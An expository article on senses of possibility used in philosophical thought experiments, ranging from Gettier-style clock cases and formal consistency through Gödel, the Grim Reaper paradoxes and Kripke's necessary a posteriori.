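# Logical and metaphysical possibility in philosophical thought experiments

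## Why thought experiments depend on what is possible

In philosophy, a thought experiment is an imagined case used to test or illustrate an idea. Many of the best-known ones aim to show that a general theory is false. The philosopher describes a situation, argues that it is possible, and points out that it would be impossible if the theory were true. Philosophers have argued in this way about knowledge, morality, language and the mind. What such an argument can establish depends on which sense of "possible" it uses, and the word has several that are easy to confuse.

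The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave one of the simplest cases in his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. Suppose a woman sees that the clock on her wall shows two o'clock, so she believes that it is two o'clock, and it is. But the clock stopped twelve hours earlier, and she happened to look at the one moment that afternoon when it was right. Her belief is true, and she has an ordinary reason for it. Yet Russell wrote, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), that someone in her position "cannot be correctly said to have knowledge".

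The case challenges the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. On that theory, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it, meaning they have good enough grounds. The woman meets all three conditions but does not know the time, so the conditions are not enough for knowledge.

The stopped-clock case counts against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief even if nobody has ever looked at a stopped clock at the right moment. The theory says what it takes to know something, so it has to hold in every possible case, including those that never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Possible Worlds* has an example in which John has two pets, both dogs, so all John's pets are mammals. A story in which John keeps a canary is no objection to that claim, because it is only a story. But the story is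 a good objection to the claim that all John's pets *must* be mammals, since John could have kept a canary. The justified true belief theory is also a claim about what must be true.

Russell himself was writing about belief at that point and did not dwell on justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*. He used the clock again in *My Philosophical Development* to make the modest point that only some true beliefs are knowledge. In *Justified True Belief*, a history of the subject, Verhaegh (2025) traces the search for an exact definition of knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s, and notes that Russell thought the word too imprecise to define. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier made this kind of counterexample famous with a short paper in 1963. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had already described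 a traveller who takes a mirage for water, walks to the spot, and finds real water under a rock.

A few philosophers resist the verdict on the clock. Adrian Heathcote and John Biro have argued that the belief is not justified, and Heathcote's reason is that knowing the time from a clock involves confirming that it is still running. *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* (2015) contains a version of the case that makes this reply harder to accept. In this version, the owner knows that the clock has always kept perfect time, but a fleck of dust stopped it exactly twenty-four hours before she looks. If her belief lacks justification, so do most beliefs people form by glancing at a clock, because hardly anyone checks first that the hands are moving. Still, Heathcote and Biro are disputing what is true in the story, and they do not object to the case because it is invented.

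### Necessary, contingent, possible

A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a person believes, and it is true or false. "It is raining" and "Il pleut" express the same proposition. A true proposition is contingent if it could have been false and necessary if it could not. A proposition is possible if it is true or could have been, and impossible otherwise. The metaphysician Ted Sider illustrates these distinctions with examples about height in *Reductive theories of modality*. It is contingently true that some people are over seven feet tall, and necessarily true that everyone over seven feet tall is over six feet tall. It is false but possible that some people are over nine feet tall. It is impossible for someone to be both over seven feet and under six feet tall.

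Philosophers make this more precise using possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could have been, complete in every detail. There is one in which you got up later this morning and one in which life never began on Earth. The actual world is also a possible world. A proposition is necessary if it is true in every possible world, possible if it is true in at least one, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others. Philosophers disagree about what these worlds are (some think they are concrete universes, others abstract objects), but you can use these definitions without settling that question.

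Logicians write □P for "P is necessary", ◇P for "P is possible" and ¬P for "not P". ◇P is true exactly when □¬P is false, so □P is false exactly when ◇¬P is true. To refute a claim of necessity, a philosopher therefore needs only one possible world where the claim is false, even if it is true in ours. Roy Sorensen, who wrote a book on thought experiments, calls those that work this way "necessity refuters". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives cases like the clock as the most discussed examples.

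A separate pair of terms concerns how a proposition can be known. A proposition is a priori if reasoning alone is enough to know it, and a posteriori if knowing it takes evidence from experience. It is a priori that 84 is not prime, because anyone can work out that it is divisible by 2. It is a posteriori that gold has atomic number 79 (79 protons in the nucleus of each atom), because scientists needed evidence to discover it. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam cast serious doubt on the natural assumption that the necessary truths are exactly the a priori ones, and gold became one of the standard examples. If having 79 protons is part of what it is to be gold, then gold necessarily has atomic number 79, even though nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone.

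### Four senses of "possible"

A proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. For example, it is logically possible that you had different parents. But many philosophers think you could not have had different parents, because a child of other people would have been someone else.

The "could" in that last sentence expresses metaphysical possibility. A proposition is metaphysically possible if it could really have been true, given the natures and identities of things, even if its truth would have required different laws of nature. When philosophers speak of possible worlds without qualification, they usually mean metaphysically possible ones.

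Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the actual laws of nature. Light travels at about 300 million metres per second and, by those laws, nothing can travel faster, so it is physically impossible for a rocket to reach a billion metres per second. Many philosophers think it is still metaphysically possible. They say there could have been a world with different laws in which rockets go that fast.

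A proposition is epistemically possible for a person if that person's knowledge does not rule it out. Hillary Clinton could have won the 2016 election, so her winning is metaphysically possible, but it is not epistemically possible for anyone who knows she lost. Philosophers also use the term in an idealised sense, for whatever pure reasoning cannot rule out. In that sense it is epistemically possible that gold has atomic number 78, though this is metaphysically impossible if Kripke is right about gold.

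On the usual view, everything physically possible is metaphysically possible, and everything metaphysically possible is logically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) illustrates this with three nested ovals.

| | Logically possible? | Metaphysically possible? | Physically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John keeps a canary | yes | yes | yes |
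| A rocket travels at a billion metres per second | yes | yes, on the common view | no |
| Gold has atomic number 78 | yes | no, on the common view | no |
| It is raining here now and it is not | no | no | no |

The order of implication for necessity is the reverse of the order for possibility. Whatever is true in all logically possible worlds is also true in the smaller set of metaphysically possible worlds, so logical necessity implies metaphysical necessity. Metaphysical necessity likewise implies physical necessity. Epistemic possibility in the everyday sense doesn't fit into these nested sets, because it varies from person to person and changes as people learn.

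Philosophers dispute both boundaries in the picture. David Chalmers rejects the outer one, holding that the metaphysical and logical ovals coincide. Philosophers such as Sydney Shoemaker challenge the inner one by arguing that a property could not exist without its causal powers. If so, the laws that describe those powers hold wherever the property exists, a law of nature could not have been different, and the rocket's entry in the table would change.

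Their opponents answer that we can easily conceive of a law failing, for instance by picturing bodies that disobey the law of gravitation. The reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Varieties of Modality* (2012), is that this misdescribes what we picture. The bodies have a slightly different property, "schmass", instead of mass, and schmass follows slightly different laws. The logician and metaphysician Kit Fine objects that nothing in our world has schmass, and that this is arguably a law as well, so a world containing schmass is still a world in which one of our laws fails. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether anything with *mass* could have behaved differently. A thought experiment in which a rocket made of ordinary matter breaks the light barrier requires that it could.

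### From what we can conceive to what things are

Chalmers describes a pattern that many philosophical arguments share. They start with an epistemic claim about what we can know or conceive, then move to a modal claim about what is possible or necessary. From that they draw a metaphysical claim about what the things in question are. Chalmers finds this pattern in arguments over knowledge, over whether the mind is physical, and over whether causation is anything more than regularity in nature.

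The clock case follows the pattern. We can conceive of someone who has a justified true belief about the time without knowing the time, so it is possible to have one without the other, and so knowledge is not justified true belief. The step from conceiving to possibility is hardly in doubt here, because someone could easily read the correct time from a stopped clock. But nobody could stage the case of the philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious person with no conscious experience, and nobody who met one could tell. The argument that zombies are possible therefore rests almost entirely on the claim that we can conceive of them.

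Arguments of this form can fail at the outset, when someone only seems to have conceived of something. For example, 8,633 is 89 times 97 in every possible world, so it could not have been prime. A person who has never tried to factor it may still suppose that it is prime, and may even picture a mathematician announcing this, but they have pictured a mathematician making a mistake.

The inference from conceivability to possibility can fail even when the reasoning is faultless. Thought alone would not expose an error in the idea of gold with atomic number 78, yet on Kripke's view such gold is impossible. Critics attack this inference most often, and they think examples like gold refute it. Defenders reply that "conceivable" has several meanings and that the inference holds on at least one of them.

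The last step depends on what the theory is about. Suppose that a rocket travelling at a billion metres per second is metaphysically possible. Physicists would not have to revise their theory, because it describes the laws that actually hold. Only a philosopher who thinks that those laws hold in every possible world would have to change their view. The clock case counts against the justified true belief theory because epistemologists offered that theory as an account of what knowledge is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists often do not specify whether they are analysing the concept of knowledge or knowledge itself. This usually matters little, since on either reading the theory should hold in every metaphysically possible world.

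The test is also better at refuting theories than at establishing them. Suppose someone repaired the theory with a fourth condition and no counterexample to the new version was possible. It still would not follow that knowledge consists in meeting the four conditions. In every possible world, a closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, but having three sides is not the same as having three angles.

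## Logical possibility: the absence of contradiction

Logical possibility is the widest sense of "possible", and logicians have defined it more exactly than the other senses. They define it for sentences in a formal language, which has names for things, words for properties and relations, and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if", "every", "some" and "is identical to". In a first-order language, "every" and "some" range over things but not properties.

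### Two definitions of consistency

A derivation is a finite list of sentences, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A set of sentences is consistent if you cannot derive a contradiction from it, meaning both a sentence and its negation.

Under the other definition, a set of sentences is satisfiable if some interpretation of the language makes them all true. Such an interpretation is called a model of the set. An interpretation consists of a non-empty collection of objects, called the domain, and an assignment of an object from the domain to each name and a set of objects from the domain to each property word.

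It is not obvious that a set meets one definition exactly when it meets the other. Half of the proof is easy. The rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so whatever you derive from sentences that are true in a model is also true in that model. A sentence and its negation are never true in the same model, so a set that has a model is consistent. The hard half is the completeness theorem, which the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1930: every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Classical Logic* gives a proof that uses a method of Leon Henkin's to build the model out of the language itself. Roughly, you add an endless supply of new names, then keep adding sentences until the set settles every question without becoming contradictory. The names themselves serve as the objects in the domain, and a name has a property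 if the enlarged set contains the sentence that attributes it. (Two names count as one object if the set contains the sentence that identifies them.)

A model can be tiny and need not resemble anything the sentences seem to be about, so it is not the same thing as a possible world.

### Married bachelors

The sentence "Some bachelor is married", or ∃x(Bx ∧ Mx) in symbols, is logically consistent because it is true on at least one interpretation. For example, let the domain contain only the number 7, and let B and M both stand for the set whose only member is 7. The meanings of "bachelor" and "married" don't affect this result, because the rules of logic allow B and M to stand for any properties.

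We get a contradiction if we add the premise that no bachelor is married, ∀x(Bx → ¬Mx), which is true because of what "bachelor" means. If *a* is the married bachelor, then *a* is married, but the premise implies that *a* is not married, since *a* is a bachelor. So no interpretation makes both sentences true.

A statement is conceptually possible if no contradiction follows from it by logic together with the meanings of its words. So "Some bachelor is married" is logically possible in the formal sense but conceptually impossible. Many philosophers also use "logically possible" for the conceptual notion. For example, Salmón (2024), in *Alethic modalities*, calls a proposition logically possible if it does not logically entail a contradiction, but he counts truths of meaning as logically necessary, so on his usage a married bachelor is logically impossible.

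Keeping the two notions apart matters because formal consistency is easy to achieve. "8,633 is prime" is formally consistent if you add no premises about numbers, even though 8,633 could not have been prime. "There is a physical duplicate of a conscious person who is not conscious" is consistent for the same reason. A physicalist, who thinks that the physical facts necessitate all the facts about consciousness, can accept this without weakening their position. The argument over zombies is about which further premises are true.

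Conceptual possibility is a stricter test, but it is less exact because people disagree about which truths belong to the meaning of a word. If being a mammal is part of what "whale" means, then a whale that is a fish is conceptually impossible. But if biologists discovered that whales are mammals without changing the word's meaning, then such a whale is conceptually possible.

Whether a sentence is consistent also depends on the logic. Intuitionists, for instance, accept "P or not P" only where there is a proof of one or the other. The sentence "Not everything is either F or not F" leads to a contradiction in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intuitionists also reject a step in the proof of the completeness theorem because it assumes that a set of sentences either is consistent or is not.

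Other logicians question the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a consistent theory either as one in which you cannot both prove and disprove the same sentence, or as one in which you cannot prove every sentence. These definitions are equivalent in classical logic but not in paraconsistent logics, where a theory can prove a contradiction without proving every sentence. A few philosophers even hold that some contradictions are true. Philosophers who argue from imagined cases usually assume classical logic without saying so.

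### Consistent and false

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms cover adding one, addition, multiplication and induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it). Since sentences and derivations are finite strings of symbols, you can code each one as a number. The claim that no derivation leads from the axioms to "0 = 1" then becomes a claim about numbers, which you can write in the language of arithmetic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, this claim is not provable in it.

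If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that you can add the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to its axioms without creating a contradiction. If a contradiction did follow, the axioms alone would prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the theorem rules out. By the completeness theorem, the axioms and the added statement together have a model. Yet the added statement is false if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Philosophers generally take the truths of arithmetic to be necessary, and on that view the statement is false in every possible world.

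Such a model must contain an object that satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of 0 = 1". This object cannot be an ordinary number, because the axioms prove of each ordinary number that it codes no such derivation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the model must contain extra, "infinite" objects that come after all the ordinary numbers. Logicians call these non-standard numbers.

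In *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, Alexander Pruss (2025) looks at which axioms the supposed derivation uses. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and it proves each finite selection of them consistent. So in the model, the list of axioms that leads to a contradiction must have a non-standard code, and Pruss shows that some items on the list are not axioms of Peano arithmetic, because they would be infinitely long. In the model, "number", "axiom" and "derivation" apply to the wrong things, and nothing in it is a contradiction derived from the real axioms.

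Adding more first-order axioms would not rule out the extra objects. Suppose we have any set of first-order axioms that is true of the ordinary numbers. We add a new name, *c*, and the infinite list of sentences "*c* is greater than 0", "*c* is greater than 1", and so on. A derivation uses only finitely many premises, and any finitely many of these axioms and sentences are true together if *c* names a large enough ordinary number. So no contradiction follows from the full set, and it has a model in which *c* names something greater than every ordinary number.

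Part of what we mean by "natural number" is surely that you can reach it from 0 by adding one finitely many times, and no set of first-order sentences can express this. Second-order logic, which also generalises over properties, can express it. But the completeness theorem fails for second-order logic on its standard interpretation, because some sets of sentences have no model even though no contradiction can be derived from them.

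*The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) describes a consistent theory that becomes inconsistent when you add a true statement to it. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. T is consistent, as we have seen. But T can prove that if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, then so is T, because T includes all of Peano arithmetic. T therefore proves its own inconsistency, and adding the true statement "T is consistent" produces a contradiction. Adding the false statement "T is inconsistent" does not. The contradiction arises because T already contains a falsehood. So it is risky to judge a new claim by whether it fits with what you already believe, since your beliefs can be consistent and still include a mistake that rules out a truth.

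In the arithmetic case we know which statement is false, provided that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Set theory has a case where we don't know whether a statement or its negation is false. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than natural numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. His continuum hypothesis is that no set of real numbers has a size between these two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Continuum Hypothesis*, David Hilbert put the question first on his list of open problems for the twentieth century.

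The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, are strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics, but they do not settle the continuum hypothesis. Gödel proved in 1937 that the hypothesis is consistent with the axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kurt Gödel*. Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that its negation is also consistent with them, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the harder half in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove this in ZFC or any weaker theory, and a proof in a stronger theory would hardly reassure anyone who doubted ZFC.

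On the usual view, either the hypothesis or its negation is true, and whichever is true is necessarily true. The other is therefore impossible, even though it is consistent with the axioms. Some philosophers reply that the question has no determinate answer, perhaps because mathematical practice does not fully fix what the terms refer to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on varieties of modality notes. If so, the hypothesis is not an example of a consistent impossibility, though the statement about Peano arithmetic still is.

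### Contradictions that are hard to find

Philosophers also lack a general way to check for consistency, which limits its usefulness. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many steps, whether a given logical expression is true on every interpretation or, alternatively, satisfiable. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the American logician Alonzo Church proved that no procedure decides whether a first-order sentence is provable, and Alan Turing independently reached the same result. A sentence is consistent exactly when its negation is not provable, so no general procedure decides consistency either.

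A computer can list derivations one after another, and if a contradiction follows from a sentence, it will eventually find one. If none follows, the search never ends, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop. Church was cautious about extending this undecidability result from provability to truth on every interpretation. That step relies on the completeness theorem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, he objected that the theorem is non-constructive.

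Many particular cases are easy. The married-bachelor sentence has only two property words, which sort objects into at most four kinds, so you can tell whether any sentence of that sort is consistent by checking domains of up to four objects. Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for the whole first-order theory of Euclidean geometry. Church ruled out only a single test that would work on any story once it was translated into a formal language.

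Even brilliant people overlook contradictions in short lists of axioms. In 1893 the German logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a work in which he tried to derive arithmetic from logic. His axioms implied that for every condition there is a class of exactly the things that meet it. This sounds obvious, and the condition of being a teacup, for example, gives you the class of teacups. That class is not a teacup, so it is not a member of itself. The class of things that are not teacups is not a teacup either, so it is a member of itself.

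In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Frege had thought about his axioms and rules for years and had stated them explicitly, which almost nobody does for a philosophical thought experiment. Yet the contradiction follows from them in only a few lines.

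### The Grim Reapers

A story about ordinary-looking events can also contain a hidden contradiction. José Benardete devised a family of such puzzles in 1964. Schmid and Malpass's *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis* gives a popular version in which a man called Fred is alive at 10:00 and infinitely many Grim Reapers have appointments to kill him. Reaper 1's appointment is at 60 seconds past 10:00, Reaper 2's at 30 seconds past, Reaper 3's at 15 seconds past, and so on, halving each time. Each Reaper kills Fred at its appointed time if no earlier Reaper has killed him, and otherwise does nothing.

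With a million Reapers there would be no problem. Reaper 1,000,000 has the earliest appointment, so it kills Fred, and the other 999,999 do nothing. With infinitely many Reapers there is no earliest appointment, and a contradiction follows:

1. Some Reaper kills Fred, because if no other Reaper has killed him by 10:01, Reaper 1 does.
2. Call the killer Reaper n. It kills Fred only if no earlier Reaper has, so Reaper n + 1, whose appointment is earlier, does not kill him.
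3. Every Reaper that comes before Reaper n + 1 also comes before Reaper n, so none of those Reapers kills Fred either. But then Reaper n + 1 finds him alive at its appointed time and kills him.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so Reaper n does not kill Fred. This is true whatever number n is. So no Reaper kills him, which contradicts step 1.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel found that all of Benardete's puzzles combine the same two conditions. An ordered series has no first member, and something happens at each member if and only if it has not happened at any earlier one. No interpretation makes both conditions true, whether or not it involves Reapers or death. The story therefore fails the weakest test of possibility, which even the idea of a married bachelor passes. Each condition can be true by itself. The negative whole numbers have no first member, and a million Reapers can all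 satisfy the second condition.

This may be why the story seems coherent. You can imagine any one of the Reapers doing its job, and it is easy to infer, mistakenly, that they could all do their jobs together. Two things can each be possible without being possible together, just as a light could be on and could be off, but not both at once. Stephen Yablo discusses a version with demons who each intend to be the first to call out "yes". Any one of them could carry out her intention, but they cannot all do so, and Yablo writes that "Logic stops them". Critics object that logic is not a force and cannot stop anybody.

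Pruss developed the objection in a 2018 book, which Schmid and Malpass quote. Suppose that each Reaper has a dial for its appointed time, and infinitely many people set the dials freely and independently. Each person could choose the time given in the story, and Pruss thinks that only a strange metaphysical force could prevent them from all doing so. He concludes that infinite chains of causes are impossible, a view called causal finitism.

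Schmid and Malpass answer with the seven bridges of Königsberg. Leonhard Euler proved in 1735 that nobody can walk over all seven without crossing one twice. In their example, seven demons each toss a coin and, on heads, make sure that a walker crosses that demon's bridge exactly once. The demons can follow their rules in 127 of the 128 ways the coins can land, but not when all seven land heads, even though each coin could land heads and the tosses are independent. Either seven heads is not a possible outcome in this set-up, or the set-up itself is impossible. We would not conclude that a mysterious force interferes with the coins, and we have no more reason to suppose one in the case of the Reapers.

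Causal finitists also argue from the principle that if some regions of space and time are possible separately, then a world that contains copies of them all is possible too, given enough room. Schmid and Malpass reply that the principle needs restrictions anyway, because without them it has consequences that many of its defenders would reject. They also describe Reapers whose actions match the rule by coincidence, without causing one another. That story is just as contradictory, but causal finitism does not exclude it. This is the stronger point, since it means that causal finitism would not remove every puzzle of this kind.

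Someone who sees no contradiction in a story may have missed one, as Frege did in his own axioms. Even a claim that is free of contradiction may be impossible. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement that it is inconsistent is impossible, yet it can be added to the axioms of Peano arithmetic without contradiction.

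## Metaphysical possibility: how things could have been

Mathematics has clear examples of statements that are consistent but impossible. Around 1970, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam independently argued that ordinary facts about planets, water and furniture provide examples too. Kripke presented his views in three lectures in January 1970, later published as the book *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He remarked that very few philosophers at the time distinguished between whether a truth is necessary and whether it can be known a priori.

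### Two different questions

Kripke illustrated the difference with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. If some even number is an exception, a finite calculation would confirm it, and the results of calculations are necessary. If there are no exceptions, that is also a matter of arithmetic and could not have been otherwise. So the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false. But nobody had proved or refuted it when Kripke lectured, and he saw no guarantee that a finite mind could.

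Kripke suggested two reasons why people had confused being necessary with being a priori. First, a necessary truth is true in all possible worlds, so it may seem that we could discover it by running through those worlds in our heads. Second, if someone knows a truth without looking at the world, it is hard to see how it could depend on which world is the actual one. He thought both ideas needed an argument.

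People can also learn an a priori truth from experience. If a computer reports that a number is prime, you may believe it because you trust the machine, whose output depends on the laws of physics and on how engineers built it. The truth is still a priori, because someone could have worked it out by calculation.

### Rigid designators

Most of Kripke's examples depend on how names work. A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world in which it picks out anything. The phrase "the US President in 1970" is not rigid. It picks out Richard Nixon in the actual world, but Hubert Humphrey might have won the 1968 election, and then it would have picked out Humphrey. According to Kripke, the name "Nixon" is rigid, since nobody else could have been Nixon. Even if his parents had called him something else, he would still have been the same man.

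We specify possible worlds by describing them. When we say "Suppose Nixon had lost", we are already talking about Nixon, so we don't need to find him by his features, even though he might have looked different and gone into another career. Kripke thought the seeming problem of how to tell which person in another possible world is Nixon came from picturing that world as a distant country that we view through a telescope.

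A description can introduce a name in two ways. Suppose someone says, "Aristotle is the greatest man who studied with Plato." If they are giving the meaning of the name, then it applies in each possible world to whoever was Plato's greatest student there. But they may only be fixing the reference, which means using the description to indicate which man they are talking about. The name then refers to that man in every world, including worlds in which he never met Plato. Kripke thought that the descriptions we associate with names don't give their meanings, since we can sensibly say that Aristotle might never have gone into philosophy. (He also argued that most speakers don't fix the reference by a description at all. They pick up the name from other speakers, in a chain that leads back to the person who first received it.)

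### The proof that identities are necessary

"Identical" here means being one and the same thing, not being exactly alike. Leech, in *The Necessity of Identity*, quotes a short proof from a paper that Kripke published in 1971. In words, it goes as follows:

1. Everything is necessarily identical to itself. For every x, □(x = x).
2. If x is identical to y, then whatever is true of x is true of y.
3. By line 1, it is true of x that it is necessarily identical to x. So by line 2, if x is identical to y, it is also true of y that it is necessarily identical to x.
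4. Therefore, for every x and y, if x = y, then □(x = y).

The conclusion is less surprising than it looks. It applies to x and y only if they are the same thing, and then it amounts to the claim that this thing is necessarily itself. "Necessarily" here means "in every world where the thing exists", since most things might not have existed.

Scholars disagree about who deserves credit for the proof that identity is necessary. In 1947 Ruth Barcan, later Ruth Barcan Marcus, compared two definitions of identity in a formal system that generalises over properties. On one, x and y are identical if y has every property that x has. On the other, for every property, it must be *necessary* that y has it if x does. She proved that things which meet the weaker definition also meet the stronger one. *On a derivation of the necessity of identity* (Burgess 2014) credits the familiar proof to W. V. Quine,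 who published it in 1953. Leech replies that Barcan's proof already contains the same three moves: identical things share their features, each thing is identical with itself, and a condition that is always met can be dropped. Her proof looks different mainly because her logical system was different.

The proof is about things, and Burgess points out that applying it to statements that contain names takes a further step. Kripke's example is the statement that the inventor of bifocals was the first US Postmaster General. This is true if Benjamin Franklin was both, as people usually say, but one man could have invented bifocals and another run the post office. The proof rules out only that Franklin might have been someone other than himself. A true identity statement is necessary if the expressions on both sides are rigid designators, because they then pick out the same thing in every world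 where it exists.

Some philosophers question the principle that identical things share everything that is true of them. Leech describes a statue in London's Parliament Square, which she calls Fawcett, and the mass of bronze it is made of, which she calls Bronze. Fawcett and Bronze have the same size, shape and location, so they seem to be one thing. But Bronze would survive being melted down and recast as a sphere, and Fawcett arguably would not. So Bronze could have been spherical, but Fawcett arguably could not. If that is right, the principle implies that they are two things in exactly the same place.

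A philosopher who finds that absurd can say that Fawcett and Bronze are identical but might not have been. This requires denying that the principle covers what is possible or necessary for a thing, which blocks the proof at line 3. Kripke called contingent identity a "dark doctrine". In his view, two descriptions can happen to fit the same object, but an object is necessarily identical to itself. Ari Maunu, a philosopher at the University of Turku, thinks that the proof fails in its usual form but that a corrected version works without the disputed principle.

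### Hesperus and Phosphorus

The Greeks called a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright body in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. At a meeting in 1962, Barcan Marcus argued that identities between genuine names are necessary, and Kripke remembered her saying that a good dictionary should be able to tell you that two names refer to the same thing. Quine objected that people learned by observation that they had named one planet twice. Kripke agreed with Barcan Marcus that such identities are necessary, and with Quine that people discovered this one by observation.

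The argument has an a priori premise and an empirical one:

1. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then necessarily Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
3. Therefore, necessarily Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Line 1 rests on philosophical reasoning, since it follows from the necessity of identity and the claim that both names are rigid. Astronomers discovered line 2. No astronomer could observe that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same in every possible world, but this follows from line 1 once astronomers have established that they are the same in the actual world.

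Suppose someone tries to describe a world in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Perhaps people there call one planet "Hesperus" in the evening and a different planet "Phosphorus" in the morning. According to Kripke, this is a world in which the name "Hesperus", or "Phosphorus", or both, refers to something other than Venus. We describe that world in our own language, in which both names refer to Venus, so Hesperus is still Phosphorus there. Similarly, two times two would still have been four if people had called it something else.

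The people in this story could have had exactly the same evidence the Greeks had before anyone identified the two bodies as one. They see a bright body in one place in the evening and another in a different place in the morning, and they cannot tell from what they have seen whether there is one planet or two. The identity is therefore not a priori. The case also involves a contingent truth, that the body in that part of the evening sky is the body in that part of the morning sky. If a comet had hit Venus long ago, Venus might never have been visible in the morning.

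### Water, H<sub>2</sub>O and Twin Earth

Putnam (1973) described Twin Earth, a planet very like Earth except that its oceans and lakes contain a liquid with a long, complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would suppose that the word meant the same on both planets until they discovered that the liquid was XYZ. Putnam used the story to argue that what is in speakers' heads does not settle what their words refer to.

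Twin Earth is a planet in our own universe, so the story supports a claim about what water is, but not yet about what it could have been. A conclusion about possibility requires a case in which XYZ had filled the lakes and rivers of Earth instead. Kripke considered cases of this kind. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold to an untrained eye but is a different substance. If pyrites had been in all the mountains where miners now find gold, those mountains would have contained no gold, whatever people called the stuff. Likewise, a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical structure would be "fool's water" rather than water.

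We can set out the argument as follows:

1. "Water" is a rigid designator of a substance, the one that actually fills our lakes and rivers.
2. A liquid in any possible world is that substance only if it has the same basic chemical composition.
3. The liquid in our lakes and rivers is H<sub>2</sub>O.
4. Therefore, no possible world contains water that is not H<sub>2</sub>O.

Only line 3 comes from chemistry. Lines 1 and 2 give us the conditional "If water is H<sub>2</sub>O, then it is necessarily H<sub>2</sub>O", which Kripke thought we can know by reflecting on how we use the word "water" and how we would describe imagined cases.

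He did not think the word "water" changed its meaning when chemists discovered the composition of water. Speakers already used the word for a substance, whatever its nature turned out to be.

The claim that water could not have failed to be H<sub>2</sub>O is compatible with the fact that chemists could have been wrong about this. "Water might turn out not to be H<sub>2</sub>O" is about what we know, while "water might not have been H<sub>2</sub>O" is about how things could have been. Putnam pointed out that cats might turn out to be robots, and Kripke added that they might turn out to be demons. If biologists discovered that cats were demons, we would conclude that cats are not animals, not that there are no cats. But since cats are in fact animals, cat-shaped demons in another possible world would not be cats.

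The statement "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O" contains no contradiction, either in formal logic or given the meaning of "water". People used the word competently for centuries before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and a person who denied that water was H<sub>2</sub>O would not have misunderstood it. Yet if Kripke's and Putnam's arguments hold, the statement could not have been true. There could have been a world in which a different substance, XYZ, filled the lakes, but that substance would not have been water. Kripke thought that people who seem to imagine water being XYZ are really imagining a world of this kind.

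### A table made of ice

Kripke made similar claims about individual things. He pointed to a wooden table in the lecture room and asked whether it could have been made from a different block of wood, or from Thames water frozen into ice. The audience could conceivably discover that the table was ice. But if it is in fact wooden, he argued, an identical-looking table carved from ice would have been a different table, even if it had stood in the same place. The claim is about what the table could have been made from originally, so it leaves open whether a wooden table could later turn into ice.

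His other example was Queen Elizabeth II. She might have grown up as a pauper, because we can imagine her life going differently from some point onwards. But suppose Harry and Bess Truman had had a daughter who looked just like her and somehow became Queen of England. Kripke thought this would have been a different woman, because a person could not have come from a totally different sperm and egg. He added that people could only convince themselves of this by thinking about how they would describe the case, and that many would remain unconvinced.

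In a footnote, Kripke sketched an argument that went beyond intuition. Let B be a table that a carpenter made from block A, and let C be a separate block. The carpenter could have made B from A and also made a second table, D, from C. In that situation, B and D are distinct tables. Distinct things are necessarily distinct, by reasoning like that for the necessity of identity. So even if the carpenter had made only D, from C, D would not have been B.

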